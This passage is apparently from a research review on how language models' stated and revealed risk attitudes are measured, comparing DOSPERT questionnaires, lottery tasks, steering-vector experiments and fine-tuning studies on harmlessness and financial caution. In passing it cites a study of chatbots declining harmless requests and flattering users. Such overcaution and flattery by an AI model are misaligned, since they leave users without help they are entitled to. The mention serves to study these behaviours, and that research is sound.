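Fish and colleagues reply that the answers are still informative. They asked each model to reflect its own preferences and say how likely it would be to do each thing in that situation. Grok 4.20 rated its likelihood of taking the skydiving class a 6 and wrote that it had a personality drawn to "exploration, discovery, and bold experiences". GPT-5.6 Terra wrote that it had no preferences and could not take classes, then gave a 3 because of the physical danger. When people compared the two models' replies to their dilemmas, they were about four times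 as likely to call Grok's riskier. Models that answer differently about skydiving, which they cannot do, can therefore also differ in the advice they give.

This reply seems right about prediction. A questionnaire can be useful even if it describes things the model can't do, just as asking about a hypothetical lottery win can help us learn about a person who never buys tickets. But Grok and Terra were chosen as contrasting examples, and other models don't fit the pattern as well. GPT-4.1 scored below average on DOSPERT but wrote the riskiest advice of all 29 models on people's own dilemmas.

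Gemini 2.5 Pro is the most relevant exception. Asked about whitewater rafting, it answered 1 and wrote that "my core programming is based on safety and risk avoidance". But the same model's advice was about average in riskiness on people's dilemmas and among the seven riskiest on the dilemmas from chat logs. Its explanation may be just what a cautious assistant would be expected to write, so we shouldn't treat it as a report of what caused the answer, or as direct evidence that safety training spreads to recreation.

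DOSPERT scores also don't show why a model avoids an activity. Fish and colleagues asked each model only how likely it was to do the activity, whereas *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) also measures how risky the model rates it.

### High and low numbers

Even if the questions make sense, a model's answers may not depend on their content. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, tested 56 models on a 300-item personality questionnaire in which agreeing with many of the items indicates less of the trait being measured. For example, "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool" both measure neuroticism, but a neurotic person should agree with the first and disagree with the second.

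People mostly answer this way. Across 20,993 people, average answers to the two types of neuroticism item correlated at −0.82. Across the models the correlation was +0.68, so models that gave high numbers to one type also tended to give high numbers to the other. Five models gave the same number to every item. Meyer and colleagues estimate that a general leaning towards high or low numbers explains 81–90% of the differences between models on this questionnaire, compared with 9–16% of the differences between people. The leaning was still present in commercial models, but weaker than in openly available ones.

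DOSPERT is especially prone to this problem because it has no reversed items. A model that habitually picks low numbers, whatever the item says, can therefore score the same as a cautious one, and the consistency check that Fish and colleagues used can't catch that habit.

The best argument against dismissing DOSPERT altogether is that models' scores on it are linked to how cautious their written advice is. The models give that advice in reply to dilemmas, without a rating scale, so a preference for low numbers could not by itself make it more cautious. But the link is modest and depends heavily on the Claude models, so that preference could still explain many of the smaller differences between models' scores.

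Replacing the human questions with ones designed for models doesn't seem to be enough either. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes 300 new items about things chatbots do, such as declining harmless requests or flattering the user. The models' self-descriptions were consistent, but they matched the models' behaviour on only one factor, wordiness. Asking a model about over-refusal may therefore not be a good way to measure it.

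### Why small lotteries fail

Lottery questions don't involve skydiving or rating scales, and economists have used them on people for decades. But when the prize is $10, many models treat the choice as an arithmetic problem. They multiply the prize by its probability and choose the lottery only if the result is larger than the sure amount.

In the scores Fish and colleagues report, 14 of the 29 models score exactly −0.017 on the small lotteries, which is what a model gets if it always maximises expected value. (It isn't zero because the sure amounts rise in whole dollars.) People's scores varied about ten times as much as the models' did. Because nearly half the models tie, we can't learn much from this test about how they differ.

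When the stakes are small, a nearly risk-neutral result may show that a model can calculate an expected value, rather than that it is indifferent to risk. Mikaelson and colleagues found such a result for GPT-5.6 with a gamble for 20 tokens. Safety training could make the model more cautious about everything else without changing this result.

Raising the prizes to $1,000 or more made the models' answers differ, but with large prizes a cautious answer is often good advice. One question offered a choice between a 1% chance of $10 million and a certain $30,000. The gamble is worth $100,000 on average. But for a person with $50,000 in savings whose utility is the logarithm of their wealth, a common assumption in economics, the gamble raises expected utility by 0.01 × ln(10,050,000 / 50,000) ≈ 0.053, about as much as a certain $2,700 would. An adviser with this person in mind would take the $30,000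 without being unusually cautious.

Researchers who use large lotteries therefore have to separate a model's own attitude to risk from its assumptions about the user's finances. A simple start would be to state the user's wealth in the prompt, which Fish and colleagues did not do.

### Claude's two scores

Claude Opus 5 chose a certain $30,000 over a gamble and wrote that someone who gambled would "almost certainly regret it", but it rated its likelihood of going whitewater rafting 5 out of 7. Most of the Claude models are similarly cautious with lotteries but bolder on DOSPERT, where higher scores mean more willingness to take risks. The seven Claude models in the main analysis average 2.97 on DOSPERT, against 2.58 for the other 22 models. On the large lotteries, their certainty equivalents average 41% below the expected value, compared with 29% for the others. By contrast, Grok 4.20 is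 bold on both tests and Gemini 2.5 Pro is cautious on both.

Fish and colleagues suggest that Claude combines openness to new experiences with caution about money, which would be a good example of risk attitudes that differ by domain. This fits the rafting answer, but a footnote in their paper weakens it. The results were similar when they used only DOSPERT's financial questions, so the models that looked bold on the whole questionnaire but cautious on the lotteries still looked bold on one and cautious on the other when both tests were about money.

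The results may therefore split by test format. In DOSPERT, the model rates how likely it would be to bet a day's income on the horses, without being told the odds or prizes. The lottery questions give exact odds, which may prompt the model to calculate or to think about someone losing $30,000. Claude's advice is fairly bold when a user describes a dilemma in words and fairly cautious when the user supplies a probability and a sum, as in the lottery questions, so the difference isn't simply between what Claude says about itself and what it advises.

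A domain explanation is still possible. DOSPERT has only six financial items, and none involves a life-changing sum, so Claude could be relaxed about small bets and careful about large ones. To decide between these explanations, researchers could give Claude the same financial decision once as a story and once as a lottery, with the same stakes and the same person affected.

### Changing self-descriptions without changing choices

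Comparing finished models can't show whether a model's questionnaire answers and its choices have the same internal cause. Researchers can get better evidence by changing one model and seeing what else changes.

In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models how they intended to play a card game and then had them play it, using 54 variations of the system prompt and other settings for each model. Stated intentions correlated with play at 0.22 when both were in the same conversation and at 0.12 when they were in separate ones. A standard personality questionnaire did not predict how the models played. Giving the models personas made their answers about themselves more consistent between conversations but did not make their play match those answers.

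Largely the same team ran a later study, *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026), which used steering vectors to change the models' activations. Activations are the long lists of numbers a model produces as it processes text. To build a typical steering vector, the researchers record these activations while the model reads descriptions of a bold person, do the same for a cautious person, and subtract the cautious average from the bold one. Adding the vector to the activations during another task should make the model act more boldly, and subtracting it should make the model act more cautiously.

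Kocielnik and colleagues built vectors in nine ways and tested them on four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, far smaller than leading commercial models. They used two games and two questionnaires. In one game, the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some carry a large penalty. In the other, it decides how many times to pump a balloon that may burst. The questionnaires were DOSPERT and a general personality inventory that never mentions risk.

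A cell is one combination of a vector, a model and a test. The researchers counted an effect only if it was in the intended direction and more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average effect of random vectors. The median effects below are also in standard deviations from that average.

| What the vector was built from | Effect on the games | Effect on the questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of a person's attitude to risk | 0 of 24 cells, median 0.7 | Median 6.6 |
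| Descriptions of a person's general personality | 0 of 16 cells, median 0.4 | Median 8.9 |
| The model's own choices in a game | 16 of 16 cells, median 42.1 | Median 1.8, within the random range |
| Instructions to take or avoid risk in a game | 11 of 16 cells, median 6.2 | 24 of 32 cells |

Together, the vectors built from descriptions shifted the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 cells but did not shift behavior in the games in any of 40. One vector came from descriptions of someone who gambles, buys volatile shares, skydives, neglects their health, bends rules and challenges authority, which is close to a definition of a general risk-taker. That vector made the models describe themselves as bolder but did not make them turn over more cards.

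Vectors built from a model's own choices had the opposite effect, and on average they kept only 7% of their effect when applied to the other game. One vector built from balloon choices moved balloon play by 1.63 on a log-odds scale but card play by only 0.03. Both games involve deciding how much risk to take, so if a single internal attitude to risk controlled both, we would expect much more of the effect to carry over.

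Instructions about risk seemed to affect both games and questionnaires, but mostly through surface features such as the size of the number in the answer. In both games, the riskier answer is the larger number. Kocielnik and colleagues built another vector from instructions to turn over "many cards" or "few cards", with no mention of risk, and it changed card play more than the vector built from instructions about risk did. When they removed this and eleven other surface features from the instruction vectors, 32% of the effect on the games remained, compared with 74% for the vectors built from the model's own choices.

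The gap also appears when the researchers put the same descriptions and instructions into a prompt. Text that had mainly affected questionnaires as a steering vector still tended to affect mainly questionnaires. One weakness of the study is that the models made single decisions without feedback. Another is that in the balloon game they put only about 4% of their probability on valid answers, so the scores come from a small part of what they would normally write. The DOSPERT results also varied between models in a way that makes their average the least reliable in the study.

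*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimated how much models' choices depend on their own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. Estimates from one game about sharing resources helped predict play in others, but standard economic tests of the same preferences did not consistently do so. The weak transfer between the card and balloon games may therefore not hold for every kind of preference, since this study measured social preferences rather than attitudes to risk.

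### Fitting the two results together

The steering study does not necessarily contradict the finding that DOSPERT predicts what models do, because the two teams measured different behaviour. Fish and colleagues found that DOSPERT scores were associated with models' written advice about dilemmas, while Kocielnik and colleagues tested games with a numerical answer. The studies agree on their most similar tasks. DOSPERT did not predict choices between lotteries in Fish and colleagues' study, and vectors that changed DOSPERT answers did not change how models played the games in Kocielnik and colleagues' study. Frey and colleagues found a similar gap between people's descriptions of themselves and their choices in behavioural tasks.

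Answers to questionnaires and dilemmas may both reflect the character that a developer has trained the model to present. A model with an adventurous character would say yes to rafting and also encourage a user to change careers. Its answers to questions about cards or lotteries would depend less on that character and more on calculation. This would explain why Claude looks bold in one format and cautious in the other, but neither study tested this directly.

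The link between DOSPERT scores and advice could also exist without any shared mechanism inside the models. A developer that wants a lively, direct assistant might train it separately to talk about itself with enthusiasm and to give less hedged advice. Models from that developer would then score high on both, even if changing one would not affect the other. Model size may also matter. Fish and colleagues found that more capable models had more consistent risk preferences, so a leading model might have a stronger connection between what it says and what it chooses than the small models whose internals Kocielnik and colleagues could examine.

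Researchers could help distinguish these explanations with a fairly inexpensive experiment. They could add the vectors that changed questionnaire answers to an open model while it replied to the 508 dilemmas, then score how risky its advice became. If the advice also changed, self-description and advice would share some of the same internal processing, and a fall in DOSPERT after safety training would be a reasonable warning that the advice had become more cautious. If the advice didn't change, the correlation between models would more likely reflect how developers train them, and a change in one model's questionnaire score would be weak evidence about the advice it gives.

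## Does training for harmlessness make models avoid financial risk?

Extra safety training can make a language model invest less, but it isn't clear that the harmlessness examples are the cause. Most of the evidence comes from *AI as Decision-Maker*, which tested the same models before and after extra training. One model bet $5.65 out of $10 on a favourable gamble before the training, $1.05 after training on harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty together, and $3.62 after training on harmlessness alone. In most of the other tests, harmlessness training alone had little or no effect.

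### Fifty models and five tests

Before training anything, the researchers gave five tests to 50 released models and repeated each test 100 times:

- Direct question: the model says whether it is risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-loving.
- Questionnaire: the model rates its general willingness to take risks from 0 to 10.
- Gneezy-Potters, after the economists who designed it: the model has $10 and decides how much to bet. It has a 67% chance of losing the bet and a 33% chance of winning two and a half times the amount.
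- Eckel-Grossman, also after its designers: the model picks one of six gambles, each with two equally likely payoffs. The safest (scored 1) pays 28 either way and the riskiest (scored 6) pays 2 or 70.
- Real investment: the model decides, on a scale from 0 to 10, how much of its money to put in a stock index fund instead of a Treasury bond. The fund returns 9.08% a year on average and the bond 4.25%, but the fund's returns vary far more.

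In the Gneezy-Potters task, a bet gains about 16 cents per dollar on average (0.33 × $2.50 − 0.67 × $1), so a risk-neutral model would bet all $10.

The models differed widely, and a model's result on one test was often a poor predictor of its result on another. Baichuan2-7B-Chat rated its willingness to take risks at 0 every time but bet an average of $5.90. Gemma-2-2B rated its willingness at 7 and bet nothing. Across all 50 models, answers to the direct question helped predict behaviour with money, but in each of the three money tests, only one of the two labels, "risk-loving" or "risk-averse", was a reliable predictor.

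The researchers then compared the models' risk rankings with a safety leaderboard from the company Enkrypt AI. Safer models tended to be more cautious, but the relationship was weak. R² was 0.091 for the questionnaire and 0.084 for the real investment test, both equivalent to a correlation of about 0.3. Even if the comparison included all 50 models on the leaderboard, a correlation of that size would be only just distinguishable from chance.

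Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an exception to the pattern. It had been through Anthropic's safety training, but it bet more than any other model in Gneezy-Potters, at $9.56 out of $10. Extensive safety training therefore doesn't have to make a model turn down favourable bets. The result also fits the later move of newer models towards risk neutrality.

### What a few dozen examples changed

To isolate the effect of safety training, the researchers trained some models themselves on a public set of questions, each with a good answer and a bad one. For example, if a user asks how to make a bomb, the good answer is a refusal and the bad one gives instructions. The set has 58 questions about harmlessness, 59 about helpfulness and 61 about honesty.

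The researchers concentrated on a small model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, because it started with few ethical constraints. The paper calls it the "base model", but its developer had already trained it to follow instructions. The experiment therefore measures the effect of a little more training on a chatbot, not the effect of safety training as a whole on a raw text predictor.

Using supervised fine-tuning, the researchers made one version of Mistral for each principle and one for all three. These are the average results:

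| Test | Before | Harmless | Helpful | Honest | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire (0–10) | 6.28 | 6.27 | 7.02 | 6.03 | 4.05 |
| Gneezy-Potters ($0–10) | 5.65 | 3.62 | 4.71 | 3.77 | 1.05 |
| Eckel-Grossman (1–6) | 4.50 | 4.05 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Real investment (0–10) | 5.84 | 5.40 | 6.92 | 6.26 | 3.49 |

Only the version trained on all three principles became more cautious in every row. Harmlessness training lowered bets in Gneezy-Potters by 36%, and the effect was similar when the researchers multiplied the stakes by 10 (34%) or 100 (45%). But it moved the Eckel-Grossman choice by less than half a step, barely changed the share in stocks and did not change the self-rating.

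In the Eckel-Grossman task, the harmless version changed least, though it should have changed most if harmlessness were what made models cautious. The helpful and honest versions picked the second-safest gamble every time, while the harmless version usually stayed near the fourth-safest. But the helpful version also put more money in stocks than the original model did, so it was not consistently more cautious.

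When asked directly about their attitude to risk, all four trained versions called themselves risk-averse in each of 100 trials, compared with 35 of 100 for the original model. This looks like the clearest effect in the study, but two of the paper's tables conflict on how the original model answered. In one, it calls itself risk-loving 54 times and never risk-neutral, while in the other it is risk-neutral in 54% of its answers and risk-loving in 4%.

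The harmless version's bets in the Gneezy-Potters task still vary, with a standard deviation of $1.54, so its lower average doesn't come from repeating one answer. *How Ethical Should AI Be?* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2024), an earlier version of the research, reported a constant $5, but it used a different Mistral model and a different gamble.

### The missing control

Training a small model on a few dozen examples about any subject might change how it answers questions about money. To test this, researchers could train the same model on the same number of question-and-answer pairs about a neutral subject, such as geography. They could also train it to prefer the bad answers. If the ethical content of the examples causes the caution, the neutral training should not change how much risk the model takes, and training on the bad answers should make it take more. The main text of *AI as Decision-Maker*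 describes neither control.

The researchers ruled out one explanation, that the model had learned to avoid anything labeled "risk" because the word appears in some of the harmlessness examples. The helpfulness and honesty examples don't contain the word, and training on those also changed the model's choices.

The version trained on all three principles also had about three times as many training examples as each of the others, so its larger shift might come from more training rather than from the combination of principles. Training a version on 178 harmlessness examples would help separate these explanations.

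It's also unclear how much more ethical the training made Mistral. Its score rose from 56% to 100% on harmlessness questions, from 50% to 95% on helpfulness and from 47% to 100% on honesty. The original scores are close to the 50% expected from guessing, since each question has two possible answers. The original Mistral may therefore have been unable to follow the question format. If so, part of the gain comes from learning the format.

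The researchers gave all the models a set of ability tests to check whether the training had affected anything besides ethics and risk. Most scores changed fairly little, but those of Mistral, the model that provides the main evidence for greater caution, fell from 70% to 17% on sentiment, from 33% to 10% on riddles and from 30% to 0% on self-awareness.

The researchers suggest that the fall in sentiment may have added to the model's pessimism. But the test measures correct answers, and a model can get more answers wrong without becoming more pessimistic. A question also counts as correct if any of five attempts is right, so a model that had started giving the same answer every time would lose most of the benefit of the extra attempts.

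### Is a model that bets nothing averse to risk?

The version trained on all three principles bet about $1 when it had $10, but nothing when it had $100 or $1,000. The original model bet between 56% and 59% of its money with each of these amounts.

Ordinary risk aversion could explain the $1. Suppose a chooser has only the $10 and values money by its square root. They would bet x dollars to maximize

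0.33 × √(10 + 2.5x) + 0.67 × √(10 − x)

which gives a bet of about $1.29. But the same person would bet about $12.90 out of $100 and $129 out of $1,000. A more cautious person would bet less, though still not zero. As long as the utility curve is smooth, a small enough bet at favourable odds always raises expected utility.

The model may have learned to reject betting altogether, at least when the sums look large. It may also have interpreted winning "two and a half times the amount" as including the original bet. In that case, each dollar bet would return only about 83 cents on average, and a risk-neutral chooser would bet nothing. Neither explanation requires the model to be risk-averse.

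A habit of picking low numbers could also explain some of the results. In every test with a numerical scale, the cautious answer is the low number, and in Eckel-Grossman it is a letter near the start of the alphabet. Asking how much money to put in the bond would have made the cautious answer a high number.

### Telling the model to take risks

The researchers also tested whether users could undo the caution. They told each version of Mistral that it was a risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse agent and repeated the tests. The table shows the average bet in Gneezy-Potters and the average score for real investment.

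| Version | Bet: loving | Bet: neutral | Bet: averse | Stocks: loving | Stocks: neutral | Stocks: averse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 8.76 | 7.16 | 1.78 | 7.23 | 4.32 | 3.56 |
| Harmless | 9.00 | 4.39 | 0.10 | 7.12 | 5.64 | 3.54 |
| Helpful | 8.62 | 6.85 | 3.92 | 8.70 | 7.19 | 4.53 |
| Honest | 4.01 | 4.10 | 4.33 | 7.30 | 6.56 | 4.27 |
| All three | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 3.92 | 3.43 | 3.61 |

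(The paper's text gives 8.16 instead of 8.76 for the original model's risk-loving bet, which doesn't affect the comparison.)

*AI as Decision-Maker* concludes that alignment creates a lasting bias towards risk aversion that instructions can't easily override. The bottom row seems to support this, since the model bets nothing even when told to love risk. But the real investment test looks more like evidence that the model has stopped responding to the instruction. A model with a strong bias towards caution should still become more cautious when told to avoid risk, if it has room to do so. This model had plenty of room, yet it put slightly more in stocks as a risk-averse agent (3.61) than as a risk-neutral one (3.43).

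The honest version had a similar problem in Gneezy-Potters, where it bet a little more when told to be risk-averse. In Eckel-Grossman, the honest version and the version trained on all three principles picked the second-safest gamble under every instruction. The version trained on all three still changed its self-rating, from 6.22 as a risk-loving agent to 4.08 as a risk-averse one. The instructions changed how the model described itself but had little effect on its choices, as did steering in the experiments by Kocielnik and colleagues.

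The version trained for harmlessness followed instructions at least as well as the original model in three of the four tests and almost as well in the fourth. In the Gneezy-Potters test, its bets ranged from $0.10 to $9.00. When told in a single sentence of the prompt to love risk, it bet slightly more than the original did, so that sentence was enough to remove any caution the harmlessness training had added.

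### The claim that 10% more ethics means less risk

The researchers estimate that a 10% increase in ethics scores reduces risk appetite by 2% to 8%. They trained four more models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B) on all three principles, then tested whether the models whose ethics scores rose most also became most cautious.

In Gneezy-Potters, a rise of 10 percentage points in the ethics score went with betting about $0.81 less. That is 8% of the $10 available, but it would be 14% of Mistral's original bet. The lower percentage comes from the real investment test, where the same rise went with a fall of about 0.26 on the ten-point scale.

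The regressions use between 2,131 and 2,500 answers but only five values for the change in ethics score, one for each model. Averaged over the three principles, the score rose by about 47 percentage points for Mistral, 37 for Llama, 20 for Qwen and 11 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and it fell by 2 for GPT-4o. Asking each model the same question 500 times makes its average more precise but doesn't add models. With five points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

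The paper describes the changes in ethics as exogenous, meaning that they come from outside the system under study. The training did come from outside, but all five models got the same training, so the differences in how much their scores rose depended on the models themselves. Mistral and Llama are small and started with scores near 50%, while GPT-4o started at 94%. If a few dozen examples disrupt small models more than large ones, small models will show bigger changes in both ethics and risk-taking, even if neither change causes the other.

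Some answers are also missing. After training, the models more often failed to give a specific level of risk, so the researchers went from 100 trials to 500. The Gneezy-Potters regression still lacks about 15% of the possible answers. A refusal to name an amount could reflect caution or a habit carried over from examples in which the good answer is to decline, and dropping refusals from the data hides that difference.

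### Forecasts of company spending

To test whether the training would matter in practice, the researchers gave the Mistral versions transcripts of calls in which large American companies discuss their results with investors. For each section of a transcript, each version rated the company's planned change in capital spending, such as spending on factories and equipment, over the next year, on a scale from "decrease substantially" (−1) to "increase substantially" (+1).

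The average forecast fell from 0.124 for the original model to 0.050 for the harmless version, 0.043 for the helpful one, 0.009 for the honest one and 0.001 for the version trained to be all three. The researchers warn that highly aligned models could lead firms to invest far too little.

However, a forecast of what a company will do is a belief about the world, not a choice between risks. Someone who dislikes taking risks has no special reason to expect Apple to build fewer offices. The scoring also gives 0 to both "no change" and "no information is provided", so a model that more often says the text doesn't answer the question will have a lower average even if it isn't pessimistic. Honesty training could easily encourage that answer, and the honest version had the lowest average of the three trained on one principle.

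The spread of the forecasts supports this explanation. For the version trained on all three principles, the first quartile, median and third quartile are all exactly 0. If the training had made the model pessimistic, we would expect many forecasts of spending cuts. When the researchers told the models to answer as a company manager and then as an outside investor, the fully trained versions averaged near zero in both roles. The researchers interpret this as evidence that training changed how models process risk, but the models would produce the same result if they habitually reported no information.

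Harmlessness training may even have made the forecasts more useful. A one-standard-deviation rise in the harmless model's score predicted an increase in actual spending almost three times as large as the same rise in the original model's score. The gain is small in absolute terms, because the regressions explain 87.3% of the variation in spending whichever score they include. The two models' scores are also almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.015), whereas a model that was just a more cautious version of the original would rank companies in roughly the same order.

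The forecasts may not come from the same models as the gambling results, either. Ouyang and colleagues reported the same three averages (0.124, 0.050 and 0.001) in 2024, when they were using the other Mistral model. Two different models are very unlikely to give averages that match to three decimal places.

### What developers' own training does

Developers train their models on far more than 178 examples, so we should also compare pretrained models with the chatbots that developers made from them. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* does this for two small models, using the Grable and Lytton scale, a 13-question survey that financial planners use to measure clients' risk tolerance. One question asks whether you would take $1,000 on a game show or gamble on a larger prize, where the riskiest option is a 5% chance of $100,000. Higher totals mean more willingness to take risks, and 23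 to 28 points counts as average.

The researchers asked the questions neutrally, then told the models to answer as a cautious person and as an aggressive one.

| Model | Neutral | Cautious | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained | 27.76 | 21.36 | 31.16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 25.64 | 14.69 | 42.15 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, pretrained | 26.92 | 17.92 | 38.16 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | 22.72 | 15.92 | 44.60 |

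Both instruction-tuned models are more cautious by default, by 2.1 points for Llama and 4.2 for Qwen. The paper classes all four neutral scores as average. Instruction tuning also teaches models many things besides avoiding harm, and the researchers used different prompt formats for the two kinds of model, so the small differences can't be attributed to harmlessness training.

The result is clearer in the other two columns, where the gap between the cautious and aggressive scores grew from 9.8 to 27.5 points for Llama and from 20.2 to 28.7 for Qwen. Developers' training made these models respond more strongly to instructions about risk, whereas the Mistral version trained on all three principles almost stopped responding to them. Mistral's behaviour therefore looks like a side effect of one particular round of fine-tuning rather than a normal result of making models safe.

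The instruction-tuned models also chose between lotteries more consistently than the pretrained ones. The best utility function the researchers found predicted 94% of the tuned Llama's choices and 70% of the pretrained one's. For Qwen, the figures were 83% and 75%. So a pretrained model may not have a settled attitude to risk that safety training could change.

### Risk aversion in twelve released models

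If safety training makes models avoid financial risk, finished models should be risk-averse, and one recent study found that they are. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models from six developers choose between pairs of investment portfolios. The prompt gave each portfolio's expected return and standard deviation (a measure of how much the return varies), and the model had to answer with a single letter.

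They assumed that a model values a portfolio as

value = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is the expected return in percent, σ is the standard deviation and β measures risk aversion. A model with β = 0 cares only about the expected return. For the open models, the researchers estimated β from the internal scores that the model gave to the letters A and B. For the others, they used repeated choices.

Every model had a positive β, from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B. This difference can change which portfolio a model should choose. Suppose portfolio A returns 5% on average with a standard deviation of 10%, and portfolio B returns 12% with a standard deviation of 35%. At Qwen's β, A is worth about 4.6 and B about 7.8, so Qwen should choose B. At Ministral's β, A is worth about 3.6 and B about −3.6, so Ministral should choose A.

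These results show that the models were risk-averse in this task, but not why. All twelve had been through their developers' post-training, so there is no model without post-training to compare them with. They could have learned to avoid variable returns during pretraining, since finance textbooks and investment advice usually treat variability as a drawback.

The estimates also depend heavily on wording. Llama 3.1 8B had a β of 0.0091 with the standard prompt, 0.0058 with a rephrased prompt and 0.0002, which is almost risk-neutral, with the same numbers in a compact format. Ministral's estimate fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043 with either change, which put it close to most of the other models. Letting four of the models reason before answering lowered β for two and raised it for two. A before-and-after study of safety training would have to use several wordings, because changing the prompt can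 shift β by more than many of the differences between models.

Buchanan and Foster also trained Llama to have specific attitudes to risk. They set targets of 0.0001 and 0.0045 for β, both below its original value, and the trained models scored 0.000087 and 0.00456 on new portfolios. If safety training made a model too cautious with investments, its developer could therefore probably correct this directly, at least for choices in this format.

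### Only money

Neither comparison repeats the Mistral experiment, so the evidence that harmlessness training itself causes financial caution still comes mainly from one small model's bets in the Gneezy-Potters investment game. The effect is large enough to justify follow-up, but it seems too narrow and too easy to reverse with a prompt to count as a lasting aversion to financial risk.

*AI as Decision-Maker* also provides very little evidence about caution outside finance. Three of its five tests involve money, and the direct question defines its three labels in terms of expected value. Only the questionnaire covers general willingness to take risks, and harmlessness training left that score almost unchanged. This is weak evidence against a general caution trait, because models' self-ratings often don't match their choices. The version trained on all three principles rated itself less willing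 to take risks, but this could reflect a general trait, a tendency to give lower numbers or a change in how it describes itself.

DOSPERT would have been a natural next test. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* uses it on models trained on lotteries, but not on models trained for harmlessness. Running it on the Mistral versions would take little effort.

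## Are released models equally cautious about money, health, ethics, social life and recreation?

Released models are more cautious in some domains than in others, but which domain ranks as most cautious depends on how researchers measure caution. On DOSPERT, a risk-taking questionnaire, models' answers indicate the least willingness to take ethical and health risks. In choices between options with stated odds, several of the newest models take about as much risk with patients' lives and farmers' harvests as with tokens in a game, and are noticeably careful only with a pension fund. When giving advice, some models send healthy people to the doctor, and many favor doing nothing in a moral dilemma. Safety training could have contributed to any of these patterns, but comparing finished models can't show whether it did.

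### One scale for tokens, harvests and years of life

Mikaelson and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, published a broad comparison of models' choices in November 2026. They tested nine models: Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. Every task worked like the 20-token gamble, with a sure amount on one side and two equally likely payoffs on the other. The researchers fitted a curve to how often the model took each sure amount:

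probability of taking the sure amount = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁u))

Here u is the size of the sure amount, and b₀ and b₁ set the position and steepness of the curve. The certainty equivalent is the amount at which the probability is one half, u = −b₀/b₁.

To compare tonnes of grain with years of life, they placed every amount on a scale from the gamble's worst payoff (0) to its best (1). A risk-neutral model switches between the gamble and the sure amount at 0.5. In the medical story, for example, a policymaker recommends one of two treatments for a devastating neurological disease. One gives patients 8.5 more years on average, while the second gives half of them 15 years and the rest 2. A model that would take a sure 6 years over the gamble, but nothing less, would score (6 − 2) / (15 − 2) ≈ 0.31.

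A model can also look cautious about a subject only because the numbers in that story are larger or further apart. The researchers therefore gave each model 16 gambles with no story and used the results to predict how it would treat any set of numbers. The difference between this prediction and the model's actual answer is the effect of the story.

The full battery has 21 situations. Eight are token games, six are stories about human policy (medicine, investment, farming, transport, education and conservation), and seven are about an AI system's own circumstances, such as its computing power. None is about friendship, sport or personal dishonesty. The battery therefore covers money well, health only through the medical story, and the other DOSPERT domains hardly at all.

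### The pension fund and the patients

The stories had little effect on most of the models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro moved away from their baselines in only one of the 21 situations, the investment story. They were not reliably more cautious about the patients than about a bare gamble with the same numbers.

If harmlessness data were the main source of caution, we would expect models to be more cautious about health than about investment, because those data cover health much more. The investment story has other features that call for care. The model manages the retirement savings of public school teachers and must choose between a fund with a certain return, such as 5.5% a year for ten years, and one that returns either 12% or 2%. At 5.5%, each dollar grows to about $1.71. In the risky fund, it grows to $3.11 or $1.22, an average of $2.16, so the safe choice gives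 up about a fifth of the expected final sum. GPT-5.6 Sol still chose the 5.5% fund in one published answer, citing the teachers' retirement security.

Models also seem to know a lot about investing. Mikaelson and colleagues found 82 answers in which a model worked out something more specialised than the simple average, such as wealth after ten years of compounding, and 74 of them were about the pension fund. Finance texts explain such calculations and also recommend prudence with pensions, so they seem a more likely source of this caution than examples of refusing to help with crimes.

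Claude Opus 5 was the exception among the leading models. It was strongly risk-averse in six of the thirteen stories and more cautious than its own baseline in nine. Its largest shift, −0.44, came in a story about autonomy, where an AI system chooses between a guaranteed number of decisions in every 100 that it can make without human review and a gamble that sets the number at either 80 or 10. That shift is equivalent to about 31 decisions. The next largest, −0.31, came in a story about how many people the system serves and is equivalent to about 15 million users a month.

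In one answer, Opus 5 chose a guaranteed 14 decisions over a gamble that averages 45, and wrote, "I don't value independent decision-making for its own sake." The researchers warn that such explanations may not reveal the real cause of a choice. But if this explanation is accurate, the choice isn't risk aversion, because a certainty equivalent measures risk aversion only in someone who wants more of the payoff. Safety training may well have taught Opus 5 to accept human oversight, but we couldn't infer from this that it had also learned to be careful with money or medicine.

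The domain changed how cautious some models were, but no model was clearly risk-averse in some of the 21 situations and clearly risk-seeking in others.

### Whose tokens they are and what they buy

In the token games, the gamble paid 20 tokens or nothing, and the researchers varied who received the tokens. In some versions they also said what the tokens were for. A human's tokens were worth $10 each, while an AI's determined either how many extra processors it would get or how strongly its future answers would be steered towards helpful and aligned behaviour. The first three columns of numbers are certainty equivalents in tokens. The last two show how much the certainty equivalent changed when the tokens had a stated use, and negative numbers mean more caution.

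| Model | For itself | For a human | For another AI | Human, with money | Itself, with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 | −0.10 | −1.06 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.48 | 9.50 | −0.25 | −0.04 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
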